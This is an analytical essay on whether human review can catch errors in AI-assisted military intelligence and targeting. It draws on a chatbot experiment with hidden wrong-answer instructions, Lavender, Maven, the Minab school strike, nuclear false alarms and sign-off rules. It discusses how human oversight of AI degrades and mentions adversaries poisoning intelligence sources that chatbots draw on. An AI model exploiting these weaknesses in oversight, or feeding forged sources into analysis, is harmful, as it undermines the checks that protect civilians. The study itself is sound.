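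The researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

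In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access scored 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, which was worse than having no chatbot. Participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 80% of the time. Access also raised people's confidence in their answers by almost 12 percentage points, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

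The 80% figure covers only participants who opened the chat, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to open it. Many participants would also have made the chatbot's errors unaided, which makes the result less comparable to cases like an invented citation, which nobody would come up with alone. The result may apply fairly well to wartime intelligence, though, because a false report that matches what everyone expects is also tempting to believe.

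Results from people solving puzzles may not apply to intelligence officers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, criticises the field for depending on lay participants and often on simulated AI. Experiments on intelligence work are scarce and small. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without an AI tool to see what it added to the analysis, a sample far too small to estimate how often analysts overlook a rare error.

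People also make mistakes without a machine. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos gave permission to fire, the shots hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the decision. A fair test of a human reviewer therefore compares the person-machine pair with the person alone and the machine alone.

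### Lavender and the willingness to refuse

During the war in Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Other widely repeated claims are that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets and that some officers approved a target in as little as 20 seconds. The academic paper *Black Box Warfare* attributes the 20 seconds to "reports", according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

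Reviewing all 37,000 names at that speed would have taken one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes per name, it would have taken about three years. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people on the list would not have belonged there.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the military's principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. But an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has complied with that principle, because it only covers who authorises force.

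Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting in The Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, a policy that tolerated a known rate of error was more at fault than inattentive officers. A more careful reviewer could not have fixed the policy, because a target with a 10% chance of being the wrong man would still have met its standard.

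The best evidence against the rubber-stamp view also comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026) reports two experiments that tested a close replica of a military targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have repeated the assumption of such bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without proof.

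That is a fair complaint, and Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations. But the result he describes is about how often people approved strikes, not whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones. Someone who is 10% less likely to approve anything from a machine will reject correct targets as well as incorrect ones. An experiment also can't easily recreate the fatigue of a long shift in a real war, or the pressure from superiors asking for more targets. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says this pressure grows in every conflict as the first list of targets runs out.

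An officer with full authority to refuse may still have good personal reasons not to. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who followed it can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Effort can also deter correction. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested, and they were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. In most offices, approving a report takes one click, while rejecting it means writing an explanation.

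### Fluent text and lost uncertainty

The Patriot crew saw a symbol, whereas a language model produces paragraphs that give reasons in the style of a competent colleague. Pfaff (2026), of the US National Intelligence University, warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that confident language and structured argument imitate human reasoning, making it harder for readers to judge whether the author, human or machine, understands the subject. People who don't understand a subject usually write about it badly, and experienced readers rely on that clue, but it doesn't help them with a model that writes equally well whether it is right or wrong.

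Fluent writing also makes it easy to lose doubts between one document and the next. For example, an intercept might mention "pumps, maybe the kind used in enrichment". A model summarises this as "pumps suitable for uranium enrichment", and an analyst who asks for a shorter version gets "enrichment equipment". Each version is a reasonable shortening of the one before it, but "maybe" disappeared at the first step, and the final reader can't tell that it was ever there.

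Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't report the uncertainty in their data or ask where the data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that language models also remove signals about who wrote a text. A reader who recognises the style of a cautious or excitable analyst can adjust for it, but not when everyone's reports come out of the same model.

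The reviewer's confidence also does little to help the next reader spot an error. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants how sure they were of each answer. Participants were about as confident when the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer as when it was set to give a right one. An analyst who writes "high confidence" after consulting a chatbot may sincerely feel confident even if the chatbot was wrong.

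### Training, displayed uncertainty, time and judging first

None of this proves that human review is useless. Its defenders can reply that most of these failures come from badly prepared reviewers and badly designed software, both of which armed forces could improve.

The West Point results are the best argument for training. Cadets take courses on military technology and AI, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, practice scores and background in AI. But cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their courses, and the two groups took the test three years apart. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show training was the cause. In the earlier nine-country survey, reliance was highest among people with a modest background in AI, so a short introductory course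 that gives people only that much background might increase their reliance.

Telling reviewers how reliable a system is seems to help if they know how to use that information. Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the instructions called the adviser well tested (8.5% versus 4.6%), whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The description made little difference to comparable members of the public.

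Written explanations are riskier. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the line in the manifest that supports a claim would meet that condition, but more argument from the chatbot would not. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in the software and trust in human officers, which is an improvement only when the software is right.

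Reviewers need more time to catch a machine's errors, but more time does not seem to be enough. When Shaw and Nave limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle, the accuracy of people working alone fell from 47% to 33%. Yet people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it, a difference too small to mean much. However, participants who received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one in about 20% of cases across all three experiments, but in only 6% under time pressure.

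Reviewers can also commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and a comparison of the other experiments suggests the same. In both aircraft studies, participants had to classify the plane before seeing any advice, and even the public switched to wrong AI answers less than a fifth of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle, and those who did followed wrong answers about four times in five. The tasks and the ways of counting differ, so judging first may explain only part of the gap.

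Judging first also gives up much of AI's benefit, because an analyst who must form an opinion on every intercept before seeing the summary saves no time. It would be more practical for the few findings that might lead to a boarding or a strike. Another officer could read the manifest and write down what the ship appears to be carrying before opening the report.

Shaw and Nave measured the largest improvement when they paid people for correct answers and told them at once whether they were right. People then rejected 42% of wrong chatbot answers, up from 20%, though the design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Intelligence staff often wait months to find out whether a report was true, and sometimes never find out. Their superiors could give them feedback during exercises by mixing reports known to be false into the daily flow. Airports already test screeners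 in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records how many the screeners catch. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them.

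## Independent confirmation and labelling of machine-generated information

Some errors leave no trace in a report, so even a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time could miss them. A second source can expose such an error if it would not make the same mistake as the first. Missile-warning crews have relied on this kind of independent confirmation since the Cold War, and their false alarms provide the best evidence of how it works under pressure.

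### Heat and radar echoes

American satellites watch for missile launches with infrared sensors, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after liftoff. Later in the flight, radars on land detect radio echoes from the missile or its warheads. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, officers look for both signals before they treat an attack as confirmed, because the two depend on different physics. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can resemble exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have detected no exhaust to match those echoes.

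Confirmation takes time because a radar can't detect an intercontinental missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after the satellites' first warning. The whole flight lasts about half an hour. The rule also has a gap, because data from both kinds of sensor usually pass through the same computers on their way to commanders.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because simulated data from a test had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar crews, who had detected nothing, and dismissed the warning within minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board.

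A faulty computer chip caused two more alarms, on June 3 and 6, 1980. NORAD's routine messages to other command posts had zeros in the field for incoming missiles, and the chip changed some of them to twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the sensors again showed no launch. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, concluded that people had correctly evaluated false information from the electronics. They could do so because they could bypass the shared computers and check the separate sensors that fed them.

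The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors themselves. A satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, judged the warning false. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but Petrov said in later interviews that he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. Soviet radars had detected nothing, but missiles from America would not yet have come into their view. The lack of radar detections was therefore very weak evidence when he had to decide, and became strong evidence only minutes later. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

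On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar crew detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. The crew thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar station. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to a serious decision. The crew kept tracking the rocket until its path clearly led away from Russia, so more data from the same radar resolved the matter, without a second kind of sensor.

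### Ten ships in 100,000

Confirmation is most valuable when the threat is rare, because even an accurate AI system can then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 merchant ships carry illicit weapons parts, and an AI system flags 99% of those ships and 0.1% of the others. It would flag about 10 ships that carry parts and about 100 that don't, so only about 9% of the flagged ships would carry parts.

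A second source then examines the flagged ships. It implicates 90% of those with parts and 5% of the clean ones. The table gives the average number of ships left under suspicion, depending on how the second source relates to the first.

| Evidence | Ships with parts | Clean ships | Share with parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system alone | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| First system and an independent second source | 8.9 | 5 | 64% |
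| First system and a source that repeats it | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| First system and a second source misled by the same thing in a fifth of false alarms | 8.9 | 24 | 27% |

The weight of a finding depends on how much more often it occurs for ships carrying parts than for ships without them. For the independent source, that ratio is 90% to 5%, or 18 to 1. After the first flag, the odds that a ship carries parts are about 1 to 10, and the second source raises them to about 18 to 10, a probability of about 64%. A source that repeats the first system agrees with it whether it was right or wrong. Its ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and adding more such sources doesn't change the odds.

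In the last row, the second source is a separate system whose output is usually independent of the first source's. Even so, a shared cause behind only a fifth of the false alarms cuts the result from 64% to 27%.

A navy that insists on both sources will also let some ships carrying parts go, because the second source misses one in ten of them. Even among the fourteen ships that remain, only 64% carry parts, so a navy that boarded them all would board five wrongly. Real analysts seldom know any of these rates, and a ship that has attracted attention for some other reason can't be treated as a random one of the 100,000. But analysts can still ask whether the second source could have got its information from the first.

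### Agreement without independence

Intelligence agencies were miscounting sources long before AI. Ahead of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US defence intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories, all based on the invented claims of one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. Readers who didn't know that the reports came from a single source could mistake them for a great deal of evidence.

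Language models make this mistake easier to make. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship may get an answer that draws on an agency's report, a news article based on a leak of that report, and a website that copied the article. A smooth summary presents these as three sources that agree. A reader would have to open all three and compare their dates and wording to discover that they all come from the agency's report, and the summary was meant to save the reader that work.

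Using the same model twice has a similar effect. If analysts at two commands give the same manifest to the same chatbot, they will often get the same misreading, and their reports will look like independent confirmation. Using a model from another company should help somewhat, but developers train their models on much of the same public text, and the same false document can mislead both models.

The US military is also moving its analysis onto one platform. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence records, and helps staff choose targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 users in January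 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Working with many systems is slow, but staff can notice when two of them give different results. Moving to one platform may weaken this check less if the old systems drew on the same databases.

An adversary can plant false reports that appear to confirm one another. A third country that wanted a clash between Washington and Beijing could forge a cargo manifest, post matching claims on a few shipping websites and leave a chatbot to connect them. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, expects AI agents to break into intelligence data and alter it, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He said the government was working hard to protect its data from such attacks. A military counter-intelligence official told Defense One that cheap deception would make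 every source of information increasingly suspect.

A second source protects against forgery only if the forger would have to falsify it separately. Faking two websites takes little more effort than faking one, but it is much harder to make a website, a satellite photograph and a customs officer's inspection all support the same false claim.

### The school in Minab

Outdated records can cause several checks to fail at once, even if nobody has forged anything. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site (The New York Times, 2026). Staff checked the target against their databases, but these still listed the embassy at its previous address. Engineers call this a common-cause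 failure, a single fault that defeats several checks because they all depend on the same thing.

A similar failure appears to have contributed to the worst known targeting error of the Iran war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards naval base beside it, but a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times showed that the school had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

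The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still had the building coded as a military target. According to preliminary findings described by The New York Times, officers at US Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer satellite imagery. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

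Plenty of independent evidence was available. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017, and the school had what Just Security called a "years-long online presence". According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database. Repeated reviews of one record add little, for the same reason that a repeated source adds nothing in the shipping example.

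Three sources later told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the software correctly flagged stale data and people overrode the alerts.

#### How many people died

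Iranian officials gave The New York Times a toll of at least 175, while Amnesty International (2026) quoted an official figure of 168. The breakdown Amnesty quoted from Iran's judiciary doesn't add up, because it gives at least 110 schoolchildren but lists 66 boys and 54 girls. The New Arab, citing Iranian state media, reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, which may mistake the total for the number of children. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), and Amnesty also adopted that number. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

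The figures of 156 and 157 are probably the best available, since they are among the more detailed. If the mission worked partly from the prosecutor's list, though, their closeness is weaker confirmation than it seems. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there is still no final count. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The US government rejected the mission's report.

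#### Whether AI was at fault

Officials told The New York Times in March that the error behind the Iran school strike was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably an ordinary human mistake. Albergotti (2026) made the same case in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writing that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that they had missed both the changes in the images and the public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can.

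Bloomberg later reported that AI had played a larger part. According to EconoTimes' summary in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that anyone checked Maven's recommendation.

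The two accounts are compatible. People left the false record in the database, and Maven then turned it into a recommendation. Staff could easily have mistaken that recommendation for a fresh assessment, though it rested on the same old entry. Speed probably made this worse. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. But the base had not moved in years, and staff could have checked it long before the war.

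Albergotti is probably right that software could have spotted the school if someone had told it to compare old and new images, but the software in use recommended the site. There is also little sign that AI targeting has reduced such errors. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm.

The military had also weakened a human check that did not rely only on the target database. Its civilian-harm teams help verify that targets are military and list places not to strike, including schools. Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike.

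Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials. Lawmakers told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the officer leading the Pentagon's inquiry submitted a first version in April but Central Command held on to it. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the findings or announced a release date.

#### What changed in Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

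The extra public information is the most promising change, because a school's website doesn't depend on the DIA's records. Having Maven recheck the same old entry would add nothing. Public information can mislead, though. Soon after the strike, accounts opposed to the Iranian government blamed a failed Iranian rocket and posted a picture as proof, but New Lines Magazine reported that the picture came from Zanjan, about 800 miles from Minab. A government could also invent a school at a base to protect it.

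Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags an outdated entry and nobody fixes the record, anyone who uses the database through another system will see the same outdated entry. The Decoder reports that the main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

### Labels, records and stated confidence

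Nobody can tell whether two sources are independent without knowing where each got its information. Four remedies address this: marking the passages that AI helped to write, recording where information came from, going back to the raw source before acting, and stating how sure the analyst is.

If the Chinese ship report had included a note that a chatbot had inferred the purpose of the cargo, its first reader might have stopped it. But a general notice that AI "assisted" would soon appear on almost every document, and readers would learn to skip it. A more useful label would mark particular passages and state what the software did, because the risks are very different when it translates a sentence, shortens it, or concludes from it that a ship is carrying nuclear parts.

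Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or software did to it. For the ship, it would have listed the manifest, the intercepts, the model, the question put to it, and the name of anyone who compared the answer with the documents. An officer or analyst could then see whether a second report was new evidence, which in this example multiplies the odds by 18, or a copy, which leaves them unchanged. The software should keep this record automatically, because a model asked to list its own sources may cite a document it never used.

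Checking the raw source would probably have exposed the error in the ship report sooner. At Minab, rereading the database entry would not have helped because staff needed a recent picture of the building. A useful record must therefore also include the date someone last checked the facts. The reported alerts suggest that a date alone is not enough if busy staff can click past the warning.

#### What existing rules require

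American intelligence agencies already have standards that cover much of this. Intelligence Community Directives 203, on analysis, and 206, on sourcing, date from 2007, after the intelligence failures over Iraq. The Director of National Intelligence reissued both in 2015. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, and to separate the underlying information from their own judgements. It lists possible deception and the age of the information among the factors they may need to consider. Directive 206 requires them to cite sources in the analysis they circulate so that readers can trace claims.

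Directive 203 also assigns percentages to terms of likelihood, such as 5% to 20% for "very unlikely" and 55% to 80% for "likely". On that scale, an analyst relying only on the first system in the shipping example should write that the flagged ship is "very unlikely" to carry weapons parts, even though the system detects 99% of the ships that do. With an independent second source, the analyst could write "likely". The directive separates this likelihood from the analyst's confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst who had guessed the error rates could write "likely" but should have low confidence in that judgment. A chatbot's percentage is of little use unless someone has tested how often such figures are right.

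These standards would catch some AI errors if analysts followed them, but neither directive mentions AI. An analyst could treat a language model as a method that needs describing, or as a tool like a word processor, which needs no citation. The directives were also written for finished analysis, not for entries in a target database. More fundamentally, accurate citations don't guarantee that the conclusion drawn from them is true. In the ship case, a report that cited the manifest and intercepts correctly would have met the sourcing rule and looked more convincing, although the chatbot's link between them was false.

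The Biden administration set a more direct rule in its October 2024 framework for AI in national security, which required agencies to warn readers when circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output. This was presidential policy, not statute, so a later administration can withdraw it without Congress. The rule is also easy to avoid, because an analyst who edits a few sentences can say that the report no longer rests solely on AI. The word "solely" also weakens the demand by Human Rights Watch (2026) that militaries not base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations, since people had also reviewed the target at Minab.

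Whether or not AI is involved, the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch noted after the strike. An internet search is surely feasible for a fixed building that has been on a list for years, but the law does not specify how many sources an attacker must consult.

American targeting doctrine includes a step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The step is optional, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab.

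## Requiring several people to sign off

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, and the next step may not begin without it. A commander in a hurry therefore cannot skip it the way they can skip target vetting, which is optional. Armed forces often require more than one person to approve an action, but their methods and reasons differ.

In joint action, two people must act together, as when two officers turn keys to launch a missile. This guards against one person who is disloyal, unstable or careless. In successive approval, a proposal passes from analyst to planner to commander, and each can stop it. This mainly prevents actions that higher authority would reject as unlawful, unwise or badly timed. In challenge review, someone outside the chain is assigned to find faults in the case for acting. This is the only one of the three arrangements meant mainly to catch false information.

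### Two keys and a genuine order

The best-known example of joint action is the nuclear two-person rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) said the rule was meant to prevent anyone working alone on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts from making a mistake or doing something forbidden. It allowed exceptions in emergencies that immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security. In 2020, the Air Force replaced the instruction with a broader one on nuclear safety.

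Both equipment and regulations enforce the two-person rule. In American missile launch centres, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry from The President and the Bomb.

The two-person rule works well because both people can see what they are checking. A second technician can watch the first connect a cable, and two launch officers can compare the codes in an order with the codes in their safe. But neither officer sees the satellite or radar data that led to the order, so an order based on a false warning would pass their check, even if a third officer with a third key were added.

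### The president's sole authority

Only one person, the president, has to approve an order to use US nuclear weapons. In August 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman learned that the military planned to drop another atomic bomb on 19 August. He told its leaders not to do so without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons, *A Sobering Duty*, 2025). The president's control of nuclear weapons therefore began as an extra civilian sign-off on the generals' decisions.

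A 1948 National Security Council paper, NSC-30, made it formal policy that the president would decide when to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* describes this sole authority as largely a matter of policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The disagreement matters for reform because a president could change a tradition with a new directive, but Congress may be unable to limit a power that comes from the Constitution.

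The US president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress to order a nuclear strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). After a warning of attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other advisers. This would be the last good opportunity to question the warning, and the advisers could say that the radar data looked doubtful and urge the president to wait. But they could not veto the order, and military leaders must pass it on and carry it out. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service.

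Officers may refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and that he expected to work out a lawful alternative. The option to refuse offers little protection against a false warning, because if everyone believed a nuclear attack was under way, an order to respond would probably look lawful.

The video explainer *What happens if a US president orders a nuclear strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress including Ted Lieu, Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren have introduced bills to limit the president's power to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Lieu and Markey's bill would require Congress to declare war and expressly authorise the strike first. In 2018, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a quicker check, in which the defence secretary would certify that an order was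 authentic and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Neither idea has become law.

Both proposals were meant to restrain a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first. A president who believed a false warning would think the enemy had already launched, so the limits would probably not apply. The limits could still help if false intelligence suggested an enemy was preparing an attack, because more people would have time to ask for the evidence.

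People asked to sign off may not read the evidence. Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise war with Iraq, partly because of intelligence that turned out to be false. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the classified intelligence estimate. Most senators therefore voted without seeing the estimate's detailed evidence and dissents.

### Reviewers who read the same report

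Suppose that each reviewer misses an error 20% of the time. If three reviewers work independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that half the time, all three rely on the same report and either catch the error together or miss it together. The chance that the error gets through is then:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%

That is thirteen times the rate for independent reviewers. The table applies the same method to other arrangements.

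| Reviewers | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 200 |
| Two, always independent | 40 |
| Three, always independent | 8 |
| Three, relying on the same report half the time | 104 |
| Ten, relying on the same report half the time | 100 |
| Three, always independent, but each missing 40% | 64 |

Going from three reviewers to ten hardly helps if they share a report half the time, because the shared report alone lets through 100 errors in 1,000. Two reviewers who never share a report do much better than ten who share one half the time. Before adding a third officer, a staff should therefore make sure the first two are looking at different evidence, just as a second sensor is useful only if it would not repeat the first one's mistake.

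These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for military intelligence. But the Chinese ship report probably resembled the extreme case, in which reviewers always share a report. Planners and commanders who received it would normally have had the same document, with its false statement about the cargo, so requiring ten of them to sign off would have let the error through about as often as requiring one.

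More reviewers also stop more sound operations. If three reviewers each independently reject 5% of true findings by mistake, and any one of them can block action, together they will do so for about 14% of true findings. That rate might be acceptable to a navy boarding merchant ships but not to an air-defence unit facing real missiles.

### Flight 752 and the missing approval

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were on high alert for retaliation. No published account attributes the error to AI, but the case is a good test of sign-offs because Iranian procedure required one.

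That July, Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew of a mobile missile launcher had failed to align its radar properly, so the operator saw the airliner approaching from the south-west when it was flying away from the airport to the north-west. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but recordings indicate that the message never arrived (Janes, 2020). Hearing nothing back, the operator judged the aircraft to be a threat and fired. A second missile followed 30 seconds later, according to Rappler.

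Under the procedure, an operator who could not reach the centre and had received no command to fire was not authorised to fire, according to the report quoted by World of Aviation. KPBS (2020) also relayed a finding that the operator could still have prevented the disaster by recognising the target as a passenger aircraft.

The centre would have been a valuable second signer because it had information the operator lacked. It had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have noticed the alignment error, according to Janes. Iran also had a civil-military coordination centre with access to civilian radar and flight data. But *Command and Control Failures*, part of a Canadian government analysis of the disaster, notes that Iran did not explain how the missile unit was connected to that system.

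On the official account, the required approval could have worked, but nothing on the launcher enforced it. The operator could fire alone, unlike a missile officer with one key. Iran could have fitted a lock that opened only with a code from the centre. But if an enemy attack cut communications, a locked launcher could not defend anyone. Iran had already accepted that risk in its written rule, which required operators to hold fire when they lost contact.

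There is reason to be cautious about the official account, because it comes from the state that shot down the aircraft, and blaming an operator who fired without approval protects the commanders who would have given it. Iran has also not convincingly explained why the operator treated flight 752 differently from the nine airliners that had left the same airport before it. If the radar was already misaligned, those airliners should have appeared to come from the wrong direction too.

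If a superior did approve the shot, a second approval did not prevent it. An officer who hears only "target approaching from the south-west" has no more reason to doubt the report than the operator did. The second approval would have helped only if the officer had compared the track with the list of departures.

### Diffused responsibility, delay and ritual approval

People who know that two colleagues will also check a report may check it less carefully. In the example above, if sharing the job makes each of three independent reviewers miss 40% of errors instead of 20%, the errors that get past all three rise from 8 in 1,000 to 64 in 1,000. If each reviewer misses more than about 58%, the three together miss more errors than one careful person who misses 20%.

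The usual reply is to name someone who will answer for the result. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes that a specific person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That makes it harder for a commander to blame the software or the staff, but a commander who answers for the whole operation may still know nothing about the cargo.

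Giving each signer a separate question and separate evidence would help more. For the Chinese ship, one officer could have read the manifest and signed that it listed the suspected parts. Another could have read the intercepts and signed that they referred to this ship. Neither could have assumed that the other had done the checking, and an investigator could later see whose answer was wrong. A third person would still have to judge whether the two findings belonged together, because the chatbot had linked them wrongly.

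Critics also object that getting several approvals takes too long, and the pace of targeting that AI companies and armed forces now describe makes this objection seem decisive. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration that AI-supported workflows in Maven helped deliver munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran, or roughly one target every three minutes.

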